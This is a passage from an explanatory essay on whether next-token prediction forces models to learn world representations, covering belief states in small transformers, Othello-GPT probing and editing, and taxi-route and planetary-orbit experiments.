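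### How much of the weather reaches the page

A basic result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what any model can get out of the diary. If the weather affects the words, and the words are the model's only source, then

I(weather; model) ≤ I(weather; diary)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. No amount of computation can add information about the weather that the words don't contain. On the first day, whether it rains is worth one bit, and the entry reveals 0.397 bits of it on average. For the wind that leaves no trace, the right-hand side is zero, so a larger network or longer training would make no difference.

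For a language model, the right-hand side includes everything it was trained on as well as the text in front of it. A model trained on an almanac and the neighbors' diaries may hold much more information about Tuesday's rain than Tuesday's entry provides. The inequality doesn't imply the total is small. It also doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract, which was the difficulty with Yudkowsky's prime factors.

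The average surprise per entry shows how much of the weather the diary leaves out.

| What the predictor has to go on | Average surprise per entry (bits) |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.993 |
| the last word | 0.877 |
| the last two words | 0.850 |
| the last three words | 0.842 |
| the whole diary so far | about 0.839 |
| that day's actual weather | 0.595 |

Reading the whole diary leaves a predictor about 0.24 bits per entry worse off than looking out of the window. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, has a name for such a shortfall, the sufficiency gap, and a condition for when it disappears. Let X be the text so far and Z the circumstances that bear on the next word, such as facts, goals or physical conditions. The text is sufficient if

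I(next word; Z | X) = 0

which means that somebody who already has the text would predict the next word no better after learning Z. The condition holds for the unrecorded wind and fails for the rain.

Corielli's own example is a source of 0s and 1s with two modes. In one, the digits strictly alternate, and in the other, each digit is a fair coin toss. Suppose the modes are equally likely at first and switches are rare enough to ignore. After five alternations in a row, an optimal predictor assigns a probability of 32/33 to the alternating mode and 0.985 to a sixth alternation. If the source is actually in the coin-toss mode, the true probability of a sixth alternation is one half, and the uncertainty is one bit rather than the 0.11 bits implied by the predictor's probabilities.

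Corielli calls this false authority and argues that it would remain even in a model with unlimited capacity and perfect training. That is correct, but the predictor is not overconfident on average. A fair coin alternates five times in a row only once in 32 attempts, so 32 out of 33 sequences that look like this come from the alternating mode. The predictor is wrong only about the remaining one, which can't be distinguished from the others using the text alone.

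In Corielli's model, an outside signal that is right with probability γ overturns the predictor's opinion only if γ is greater than the probability the predictor assigns to the wrong mode. After one "umbrella", the probability of rain is 0.889. If a neighbor who is right 85% of the time then reports a dry day, that probability falls only to 0.585, whereas a neighbor who is right 95% of the time would lower it to 0.296. The predictor must also have learned what the neighbor's reports mean, which Corielli treats as a separate requirement.

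### Belief states inside small transformers

Nothing above establishes what training does to an actual network. Shai and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on processes simple enough for the researchers to calculate every belief state. The networks had four layers, 64-dimensional internal activity and a context window of ten tokens.

The first process, Mess3, is like a diary with three kinds of weather. Each of its three hidden states persists with probability 0.9 and has one letter that the process emits 85% of the time in that state. A belief state is now a set of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each hidden state. When the researchers plotted the belief states for every possible sequence of letters, the points formed a fractal, a pattern of triangles within triangles.

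They then fitted a linear regression from the network's 64 activity values to the three probabilities, and its predictions closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern sharpened gradually during training, and it held when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the predictions collapsed to a single point in the middle of the triangle. This control tests whether a regression with 64 inputs might be flexible enough to produce almost any shape.

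Mess3 is an easy case in one respect, because the beliefs can be calculated from the next-letter probabilities. The probability of the letter A is 0.114 + 0.659 times the belief in the first hidden state, and the other letters follow the same pattern. As with the diary, a network that predicts accurately must therefore carry the beliefs in its output. The regression also shows that the network stores them in a simple, undistorted form.

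The second process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and starts again. It is a better test because many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next bit, so a network could match those probabilities at a given step without keeping the states apart. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between belief states in the network's internal activity matched those between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit, but matched the distances between next-bit predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network had kept distinctions that did not yet affect the next-bit probabilities. These were spread across layers, so the researchers had to combine the activity of every layer to recover the full pattern.

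This is good evidence that the networks encode belief states, but the researchers did not test whether altering those states would change the output to match, or whether the network updates them by Bayes' rule. The processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens. Belief states for natural language would need more dimensions than a network has, so any network that represents them must compress them. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the second process perfectly without storing its belief states in linear form. Optimal prediction therefore does not require the linear form, although training tends to produce it.

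### Walkers on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) summarizes two follow-ups to this work. Piotrowski and colleagues proposed and tested a way for a transformer's attention layers to carry out belief updating, and Riechers and colleagues extended the analysis to recurrent networks and a wider class of processes.

In the grid-walker experiments, a walker starts at the center of a grid, moves left, right, up or down, and must arrive at a set endpoint after exactly twenty steps. The network reads up to eight moves and predicts the next one. The walker's position and the number of steps taken are enough to predict the rest of the walk, but predicting just the next move requires less information. In one version, the researchers placed obstacles so that three squares have the same probabilities for the next move but different probabilities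 for later moves.

The transformers reached the lowest possible loss in every version. A linear probe could recover the walker's position and the time right after the attention layer, in a form that was nearly the same whether the walk had one endpoint, two endpoints or obstacles. Later layers converted this into next-move probabilities, which differed between versions. Recurrent networks reached the same loss but had no separate stage at which position appeared in this form. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore organize the same information differently.

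The walker's position is also easy to compute from the input. Its coordinates are the number of right moves minus left moves and the number of up moves minus down moves, so averaging the moves nearly recovers it. By Li and colleagues' standard, this representation therefore hardly counts as a learned world model. The belief states of Mess3 are a stronger case, because updating them involves a division at every step and simply counting letters isn't enough to compute them.

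### Could a table do the same?

Under Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorem, an optimal predictor must separate pasts that have different futures, but it may also separate pasts that have the same future. A lookup table with one row for every possible past separates all of them, so it satisfies the theorem without calculating anything. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes any optimal predictor other than the causal states as "really a disguised version of the causal states". The table's rows aren't grouped into causal states, so this description is true of it only in the sense that somebody could group them afterwards.

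Optimal prediction requires a belief state in the sense that the right distinctions must affect the output. The mathematics of prediction alone doesn't establish that the predictor must contain a compact quantity that it updates as the text goes on. The case for that stronger claim depends on how large a lookup table would have to be to make the same predictions.

A table covering twenty days of the diary needs about a million rows, which any laptop can store. A table covering one year needs 2³⁶⁵ rows, or about 10¹¹⁰. The three formulas give the same predictions using a few constants and one running number.

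Most of the 10⁹⁴ twenty-token openings counted earlier are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) suggests a fairer estimate, which multiplies the vocabulary size by the number of plausible continuations at each later step. Vocabularies typically have 30,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026). With 50,000 tokens and ten plausible continuations at each step, there are about 5 × 10²³ sensible openings of twenty tokens and 5 × 10¹⁰³ of a hundred. A network with a trillion parameters could not store a row for each, so it has to use the same parameters for many different pasts.

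A network can share parameters without tracking beliefs, though. In the diary, a table of the last three words has only eight rows, yet it comes within a few thousandths of a bit of the optimum, because the weather changes so often that old entries barely help with prediction. A trained network could stop at something like this table and have almost no excess loss. But in a novel, a letter that a character hides in chapter two may determine a word in chapter thirty. A short table misses such connections, and a table long enough to catch them would be too big to fit in the network. The network would instead need rules that carry information forward, but these need not add up to a model of the events.

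A table built from a thousand thirty-day diaries would have no row for most new ones, because about a billion are possible. A network that had learned the three formulas would handle them all. Low loss on the training diaries can't distinguish such a network from the table, and the grid-walker experiments don't settle the question either. Eight moves allow at most 65,536 different walks, and the researchers scored their networks on the complete set, noting that this does not measure generalization. To rule out memorization, a test must use sequences that were not in the training data, from a world with far more possible sequences than the network could have stored.

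## Othello: a board recovered from lists of moves

Othello has far too many possible games for a network to store, but a list of at most sixty squares completely records any one of them. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the center. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reduces the rules to three conditions. A player must choose an empty square, trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has on the board, and move in turn. The trapped discs then change color. A player with no legal move misses a turn, and when neither player can move, whoever has more discs wins.

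Which moves are legal depends on the colors of the discs, and the list of moves doesn't include them. In this example, letters label rows and numbers label columns. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, while D5 and E4 are white. If black opens at C5, the white disc on D5 lies between two black ones and turns black. White might reply at C6, which traps D5 along a diagonal and turns it white again. White might instead reply at C4, which turns D4 white and leaves D5 black.

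| Moves so far | D4 | D5 | Can black play D6 next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5, C6 | black | white | yes, trapping D5 |
| C5, C4 | white | black | no |

Neither list mentions D4 or D5, but a predictor has to account for both to get D6 right. If players pick at random among their legal moves, the optimal predictor gives each of those moves the same probability and everything else zero. After C5, white has three legal replies, so the entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A predictor given only the 59 empty squares would have an average loss of 5.88 bits. Using the disc colors therefore reduces the loss on that move by 4.3 bits, more than the murderer's name did over a whole novel.

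### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. It had eight layers and a vocabulary of sixty tokens, one for each square that starts empty. Each token began as a random vector, so nothing in the input marked C4 as a neighbor of B4. They trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and another on part of a collection of about 140,000 games between human players.

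On games held back from training, the first version's top guess was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The version trained on human games made illegal guesses 5.17% of the time. To test for memorization, Li and colleagues retrained the network without any game that opens at C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02%. Some test positions could still have come up in training, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position, but the move lists that led to them in the test had not.

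The researchers then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, was wrong on at least 20% of squares. A slightly more complex probe, itself a small neural network, was wrong on 1.7% when it read the seventh layer. The same kind of probe was wrong on more than 25% when it read an untrained network. An untrained network's activity still carries some information about the moves, so if the probe had been computing the board itself, it should have done much better on the untrained network.

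Li and colleagues edited this board to test whether the network used it. They took a partial game, chose one disc, and adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output changed to the opposite color. They had to repeat the adjustment in several successive layers, because later layers otherwise drew on unedited information and partly undid the change. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves, counting the legal moves left out and the illegal moves included.

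| Edited boards | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The second row is more impressive because no legal game leads to those boards, so the network could not have stored the right moves for them from its training data. It must have been applying something like the rules of capture to whatever board its activity encoded.

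### "Mine" and "yours"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler representation of the board in the same network. They trained their probes to label each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe was right on up to 99.6% of squares with these labels, but never on more than about 75% when the labels were black and white.

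The first linear probes failed because they looked for black and white discs, while the model labels discs as "mine" or "yours". A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so recovering its color requires combining the label with whose turn it is, which no weighted sum can do. The relative labels also suit the task better, since the capturing rule is the same for both players when stated in terms of "my" discs and "your" discs.

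The linear code made editing much easier. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a single vector to the network's activity in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They could also erase a disc, which left 0.02 errors.

Telling empty squares from occupied ones requires only a record of past moves, because any square named in the list has a disc on it for the rest of the game. The network has almost all of this information after the attention step of its first layer. By the standard that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later proposed, occupancy therefore hardly counts as learned. The colors are a better test, since a disc can change color many times without its square appearing in the list again.

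*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, a later study, describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to find the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from around the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal, so the network may use a cruder rule, such as checking whether an empty square is surrounded by certain discs. Editing the network's board after move thirty still changed the predictions as it should, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. The board therefore contributes to late predictions, although the network also seems to use shortcuts.

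Othello-GPT is also not quite an optimal predictor. Its top guess is almost always legal, but Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it assigns to illegal moves rises as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% by move 58. That error adds at least a tenth of a bit to its loss on that move.

### Seven more models and three more games

A result from one network might be a fluke. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of over 20 million random games, each model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Models pretrained on ordinary text did no better than models trained from scratch, and often did worse when trained on fewer games. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, between 3% and 6% of attempts failed.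 That is more than the one-move error rate would suggest, since after a legal first move, the second is just another one-move prediction from a legal game.

Yuan and Søgaard also wanted evidence that didn't depend on probes. They looked for a linear map that would turn one model's internal activity into another's. After mapping, the pairs they compared had similarities from 69% to 97%. They regard this as stronger support for an inner board than the earlier work, but it is weaker in one important way, because the method compares the models only with each other, not with the actual board. Two models that both stored a good record of past moves might also match. The models in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made illegal moves about a quarter to a third of the time or more. The low error rates after full training are more persuasive,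 though they don't show how the models achieve them.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line, so the same list of moves can lead to a different board. A probe trained on one game's boards could be used to edit the network's representation of the other game's boards almost as effectively as a probe trained on that other game. Another variant kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The network's representations of the two versions matched closely after one was rotated onto the other, which suggests that they reflect the layout of the board rather than the particular tokens.

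The mixed games also bring back the uncertainty of the weather diary. Early in a game, the moves may be legal under both sets of rules, and the optimal predictor must then average the two sets of predictions:

P(move) = P(game 1 | moves so far) × P(move | game 1) + P(game 2 | moves so far) × P(move | game 2)

An optimal predictor has to estimate which rules apply and track what each would do to the board. The networks came close to this optimum, all scoring above 0.98 on a scale where 0 is a uniform guess and 1 is zero excess loss.

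### Discs that don't affect the next move

Different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found that models retrained to output the board often recovered only enough of it to get the legal moves right. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, use the way networks are trained to explain why one would encode more than that. They call a feature useless for the next token if some optimal predictor of that token could omit it. In Othello, they count a disc as useless at a given point in the game if changing its color would leave the set of legal moves the same.

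A disc's color may be irrelevant to predicting one move but decisive for predicting the next. Suppose a row begins with an empty square, a black disc, and a disc X, and it is black's turn. Whatever the color of X, black can't capture anything along this row by playing on the empty square, because the first disc in line is already black. On the next turn, however, white can capture the black disc from that square if X is white.

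Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss at every position in the list. Rofin and colleagues prove that, for the network's activity at any one position and layer, this adjustment splits exactly into three parts:

- **Direct learning** comes from the prediction made at that same position. It rewards encoding X only if X affects the very next move.
- **Preparation for later tokens** comes from predictions further along the list. A transformer's later positions can read the activity at earlier ones, so training can reward storing X now because a later prediction will use it.
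- **Sharing across positions** comes from everything that doesn't pass through the activity in question. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so if discs like X matter elsewhere in the game, the weights that encode them there will also encode X here.

The term "pre-caching", meaning a model's preparation for later tokens, comes from *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* by Wu, Morris and Levine (2024). The paper contrasts it with "breadcrumbs", in which the information most useful for the present token happens to be useful later too. To separate the two, the researchers trained models while blocking the training signal from later predictions to earlier activity. This only slightly worsened the predictions of a small language model such as GPT-2, but pre-caching became more important in larger models.

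A toy task shows why the signal from later tokens can be essential. Rofin and colleagues gave a small transformer ten random tokens, then asked it to name the token that had most often followed the letter A. The natural solution is to mark each token that comes after an A, but the marks don't help predict the random tokens themselves. Ordinary networks got the first answer right at least 99% of the time. Blocking the signal from later tokens reduced accuracy to 76%.

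The Othello experiment trained a six-layer network on about five million random games and fitted linear probes to the board. A second training run used the same starting weights and the same order of games. At each step of this run, the experiment measured how far each part of the weight update moved the encoding of a disc toward its final form. The totals have no natural unit, but a positive total means that part of the update helped to build the encoding.

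| Route | Discs that affect the next move (95% interval) | Discs that don't (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Preparation for later tokens | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Sharing across positions | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning had no detectable effect on the discs that don't matter for the next move, as the theory predicts. The other two routes still led the model to encode them, and sharing probably contributed most. The combined intervals don't overlap, and the probes likewise recovered these discs less accurately than the discs that do matter in every layer, with the gap widening toward the output.

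The figures cover sixteen central squares at every fourth move and come from a single training run, so the intervals can't reflect variation between runs. The small contribution from preparation may also understate its importance. When the researchers blocked it entirely, training became unstable, the network predicted moves less well, and its encoding of the board was much poorer. Determining who owns a disc takes several rounds of attention, and without preparation, training does little to make the network store the intermediate results.

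### What prediction forces in Othello

The general rule from the weather diary implies that an optimal predictor of random games must distinguish any two lists of moves that allow different continuations, but it doesn't have to store a complete board at each step. A transformer can look back at the whole list, so in principle it could work out only the discs that matter for the next move and start again on the following turn. Optimal prediction requires only that the network respond correctly to the board. The network stores the full board, including discs that don't matter yet, because of how networks learn.

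That result is still strong evidence against the view that predicting sequences can only produce surface statistics. Othello-GPT's training data contained only moves, with no picture of the board, no rules and no information that squares have neighbors. Training still produced an encoding of the board, and the edits show that the network uses it. These experiments don't establish that this encoding would carry over to a new task.

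### Why Othello is a favorable case

In Othello, the moves and the fixed rules together determine a unique board at every step, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out. Someone who knows the rules and has the list of moves would learn nothing more by looking at the board, whereas even a perfect reader of the weather diary stayed uncertain about the rain. The belief state is therefore the world state, held with certainty. The lists are also complete and accurate, and the rules are the same in all 20 million games.

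The random games have no players to model either. Human players choose moves to win, so predicting their moves well means predicting their plans. Li and colleagues measured which discs most affected each prediction. The network trained on random games depended almost entirely on the discs that made a move legal, while the one trained on human games depended on many others across the board. That second network's higher rate of illegal moves probably has more to do with the small number of human games. When Yuan and Søgaard trained models on 20,000 games of each kind, those trained on human games made fewer illegal moves.

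The world is also tiny. About 100 bits are enough to specify an Othello board, and almost every token depends on it. The burning rate of a candle, by contrast, might affect one word in a thousand novels. Even with such a strong incentive to model the board, learning took a lot of data. After two million random games, or roughly 120 million moves, Yuan and Søgaard's models still chose an illegal move between 8% and 17% of the time.

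## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: accurate prediction from a wrong model

Othello-GPT predicts legal moves almost perfectly, and its encoding of the board is almost correct. Networks trained on taxi routes and planetary orbits also predict almost perfectly, but the street map and the law of gravity that researchers inferred from the networks' outputs were badly wrong. This is puzzling because perfect prediction of the routes would be enough to work out where the streets are.

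### What perfect prediction guarantees

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proved a theorem about systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules about which tokens can follow in each. On a street map, the state is the taxi's current junction and the tokens are turns. They define a model as *recovering* the map if it can generate every route the streets allow and no others. By the theorem, a model recovers the map if and only if, after every legal route, it gives a positive probability to every legal next turn and zero to every illegal one.

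Take a map with four junctions at the corners of a square and two-way streets along every side but the west.

| Junction | Legal turns |
|---|---|
| A (southwest) | east to B |
| B (southeast) | west to A, north to C |
| C (northeast) | south to B, west to D |
| D (northwest) | east to C |

A model that always gets the legal next turns right can generate every legal route and no illegal ones. Take the route "east, north, west" from A. East is legal at A, so the model can generate it. The taxi is then at B, where north is legal, and after that at C, where west is legal, so the model can generate the whole route. It can't generate "east, south" from A, because south is illegal at B and has zero probability there. The same reasoning covers routes of any length, since a route is legal exactly when each of its turns is. Conversely, a model that generates exactly the legal routes must get the legal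 next turns right, because it can add a turn to the current route exactly when the longer route is legal.

One prediction is not always enough to identify a junction. Junctions A and D both allow only a turn east, but "east, north" is legal from A and illegal from D. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about such systems, guarantees that any two states that really differ have some continuation that is legal from only one of them.

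The theorem concerns only which turns are possible, so a model could meet its condition and still assign very inaccurate probabilities to the legal turns. It also concerns only outputs, so a large enough lookup table would count as recovering the map. An optimal predictor meets the condition only if the training routes use every legal turn. If drivers always take the shortest route, the optimal predictor gives zero probability to legal turns off that route, and it doesn't need to represent the streets they lead to.

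### Directions in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested networks on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. They took pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi records and generated routes between them. Each text gives a starting junction, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random routes.

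All three networks did well by the usual measures. Their top prediction was a legal turn almost 100% of the time. For pairs of starting points and destinations that were not in the training data, 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes produced the shortest one 97% of the time. A linear probe correctly identified the taxi's current junction from the networks' activity in more than 90% of cases.

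The researchers then checked whether each network treats a place the same way however the taxi got there. They picked two routes to the same junction, with the same destination, and generated thirty continuations of one route. The network passed only if every turn in those continuations also had a probability above 1% when they followed the other route.

They also tested whether the networks can tell places apart, using continuations that are legal from one place but not from another. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also allows only from the correct place. Precision is the share of continuations the network allows from only one of the two places that are in fact legal only from that place.

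| Training routes | Legal top choice | Same place recognized | Different places: precision | Different places: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| shortest, altered street lengths | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| random | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The low scores in the top two rows are not necessarily prediction errors, because even an optimal predictor of shortest routes would reject many legal continuations that never appear in its training text. The network trained on random routes is a fairer test of the theorem. It distinguished different places almost perfectly, but half the time it failed to recognize that two routes led to the same place.

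That 50% score is also less bad than it looks, because the test is so strict. If each of the thirty continuations had fifty turns, and disagreements were independent, one disagreement in about 2,200 turns would make half the pairs fail. When the researchers compared only the next turn, the network scored 100%.

To see what map the outputs implied, the researchers generated 6,400 routes between random pairs of junctions and drew the streets those routes would need. Their algorithm added a false street only when a route required one. The map for the network trained on random routes had streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that could only exist as flyovers. About a fifth of its routes were invalid, a much higher share than on trips like those in its training data. The researchers also put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, and the resulting map was much closer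 to the real one, which indicates that the network's errors were not just random.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines the inside of the same network and reports a highly faithful map of Manhattan. It points out that a map drawn from the network's outputs can't show whether the internal map is bad or the network goes wrong in locating or steering the taxi. On this account, the network's errors come from poor use of a good map.

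Either fault matters to a driver who has to leave the planned route. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the turns each network chose with random legal turns that still left a valid route to the destination. The table shows the share of trips for which the network still produced a valid route.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
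| shortest, altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Changing 1% of turns spoiled almost a third of the trips for the network trained on shortest routes. The network trained on random routes, whose data included taxis wandering in every direction, tolerated far more disruption. With 75% of turns changed, its score fell to 51% when the researchers forced the legal turn it had assigned the lowest probability instead of a random one.

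### How a small average error hides a wrong map

The four-junction map shows that a predictor can be almost perfect on average and still fail as soon as something unusual happens. Suppose taxis start at A or D equally often and nearly always shuttle east and west. After driving east, they go back west 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, they take the street along the east side, which runs north from B and south from C.

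A predictor that uses only the last turn predicts "east" with certainty after "west". After "east", the taxi could be at B or C, so the predictor gives "west" a probability of 0.99 and "north" and "south" 0.005 each. Its top choice is always legal. Without the taxi's position, its loss is one bit higher on the 1% of turns after "east" that go north or south, which averages about 0.005 bits per turn overall.

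If roadworks then close the street to the west, this predictor has to choose between north and south. It assigns them equal probability, so half the time it picks a street that doesn't exist. The right detour depends entirely on which street exists, a fact that rarely mattered on the training routes.

Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. Players drop discs until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board. But every move it predicts is legal when no column is full, which is the case for (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of all combinations of column heights if each counts equally.

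### Orbits without the law of gravity

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts the motion of planets has found the law behind it. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the early seventeenth century, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to falling objects and tides:

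F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them.

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and wrote each one as a list of positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and used the bins as tokens. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. When predicting one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

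To find out whether the network had also learned Newtonian mechanics, they used what they call an inductive-bias probe. Unlike the probes in the Othello experiments, it does not read facts off a network's activity. It retrains the network on a little new data and examines how the network fills in the rest:

1. Choose the facts that a correct model should track. For orbits these are the relative positions, the relative velocities and the masses.
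2. Invent a quantity that depends only on those facts, such as a weighted sum of them, and calculate it for 100 examples.
3. Retrain a copy of the network on the 100 examples, then record its outputs for other orbits.
4. Repeat this with 100 invented quantities, starting from the original network each time.
5. Check whether orbits in similar states get similar outputs across the copies, and whether orbits in different states get different ones. An "oracle" that receives the true state directly provides the standard for comparison.

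The network did poorly. It often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

The researchers also retrained it to output the force on a planet. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then retrained it on force strengths from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit its outputs. In five samples the program found five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave the program the oracle's outputs instead, it found Newton's law every time.

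A planet's positions may not contain enough information to determine the force on it. In these simulations the planets don't pull on each other and the sun barely moves, so a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, although the force on it is proportional to that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two true force values from every test orbit in the retraining data. The masses stay the same along an orbit, so the network only had to work out how the force changes with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other. The resulting formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which falls with distance but is still wrong.

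However, predicting these orbits doesn't require calculating a force. A lone planet around a sun traces an exact ellipse, so a predictor could be optimal by fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions and working out how fast the planet moves along it. The experiment therefore shows that what the network learned for predicting positions did not carry over to predicting forces. It doesn't show that the network predicts orbits badly or that Kepler's description is false.

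Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three language models of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, and had to supply the missing values. Most of the results were poor, even though the models' training text discussed gravity at length. The prompt did not identify the values as forces, so the models first had to recognize the problem, which had probably appeared many times in their training.

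### Kepler or Newton, depending on the context

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the coordinates were tokenized. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training as a random vector, so at first nothing in the network indicates that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In the network Vafa's group released, the best linear fit between the trained vectors and the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86. When Liu's group used that fit to redraw a circular orbit, the orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Using fewer bins or more data improved the fit.

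They then replaced tokens with coordinates, which the transformers predicted directly. Small errors built up until planets fell into the sun or flew off, but adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this. The resulting networks predicted simplified orbits better than networks with tokens did, at every amount of data tested.

The networks still didn't necessarily encode the force precisely. That depended on how many past positions they could see.

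| Past positions available | Fit of a linear probe for the force (R²) | Fit of a linear probe for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Newton's laws explain why two positions lead to the force. If the time step Δt is short, then approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The two positions give the planet's present motion, and the network then needs only the acceleration due to gravity. With a hundred positions, it can fit the whole ellipse and continue the curve.

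The networks with more context predicted better, which is the most important result for the question of what optimal prediction requires. An ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two, so the networks that encoded the force most precisely predicted worse. They encoded it because the researchers had withheld information that would have made it unnecessary. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network that encodes the force would cope better with unfamiliar systems, but they did not test this. They also did not test whether altering the encoded force changes the predicted path.

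### Did retraining destroy the evidence?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the inductive-bias probe because retraining changes the network and can erase the knowledge the probe is meant to detect. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the network's weights fixed and fitted only a linear readout of the force. On fifty kinds of orbit outside the training range, the readout had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full retraining, the correlation was 0.05. A linear readout of the raw positions reached 0.45, so a good part of the accuracy came from the network's processing.

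They also found a likely cause of the damage. The original training data covered suns of many masses, but in the retraining data every sun had the same mass. During retraining, the network partly lost its encoding of speed and distance but kept its encoding of mass. A formula fitted to the readout from the unchanged network contained a 1/r² term and a leftover term that depends on distance and the sun's mass.

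The force signal was strongest in the network's ninth block of layers, which helps reconcile this result with the scrambled coordinates that Liu's group found. That group examined the vectors at the network's input, and later layers can partly correct poor coordinates. The correction was far from complete, since the readout's average error was 24.5%, while the predictions of position were nearly perfect.

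Retraining can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues found that full retraining produced fairly accurate estimates of energy in a simulation of an exploding star, even though the original networks had predicted the simulation badly. The network had evidently learned the new task from the retraining data. A test based on retraining therefore doesn't separate what the network already knew from what it learns or loses during retraining.

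The objection weakens the claim that the network had no trace of Newton's law, but not the finding about new tasks. Developers adapt networks by retraining them, and here retraining did not preserve the encoded force well enough to help.

### Training a network to look further ahead

Other researchers have kept the taxi routes and changed the training task. One alternative is *multi-token prediction*, in which a network predicts several future tokens at once. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) combine next-token prediction with training that makes the network's next internal state predictable from its current one and the next token. They prove that if both kinds of prediction are exact, each internal state must hold a complete belief state. Ordinary next-token training does not guarantee this for a transformer.

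They tested the methods on Vafa's random routes.

| Training task | Same place recognized | Valid trips with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|
| next token | 65% | 85% |
| several tokens at once | 64% | 95% |
| next token and next internal state | 71% | 95% |

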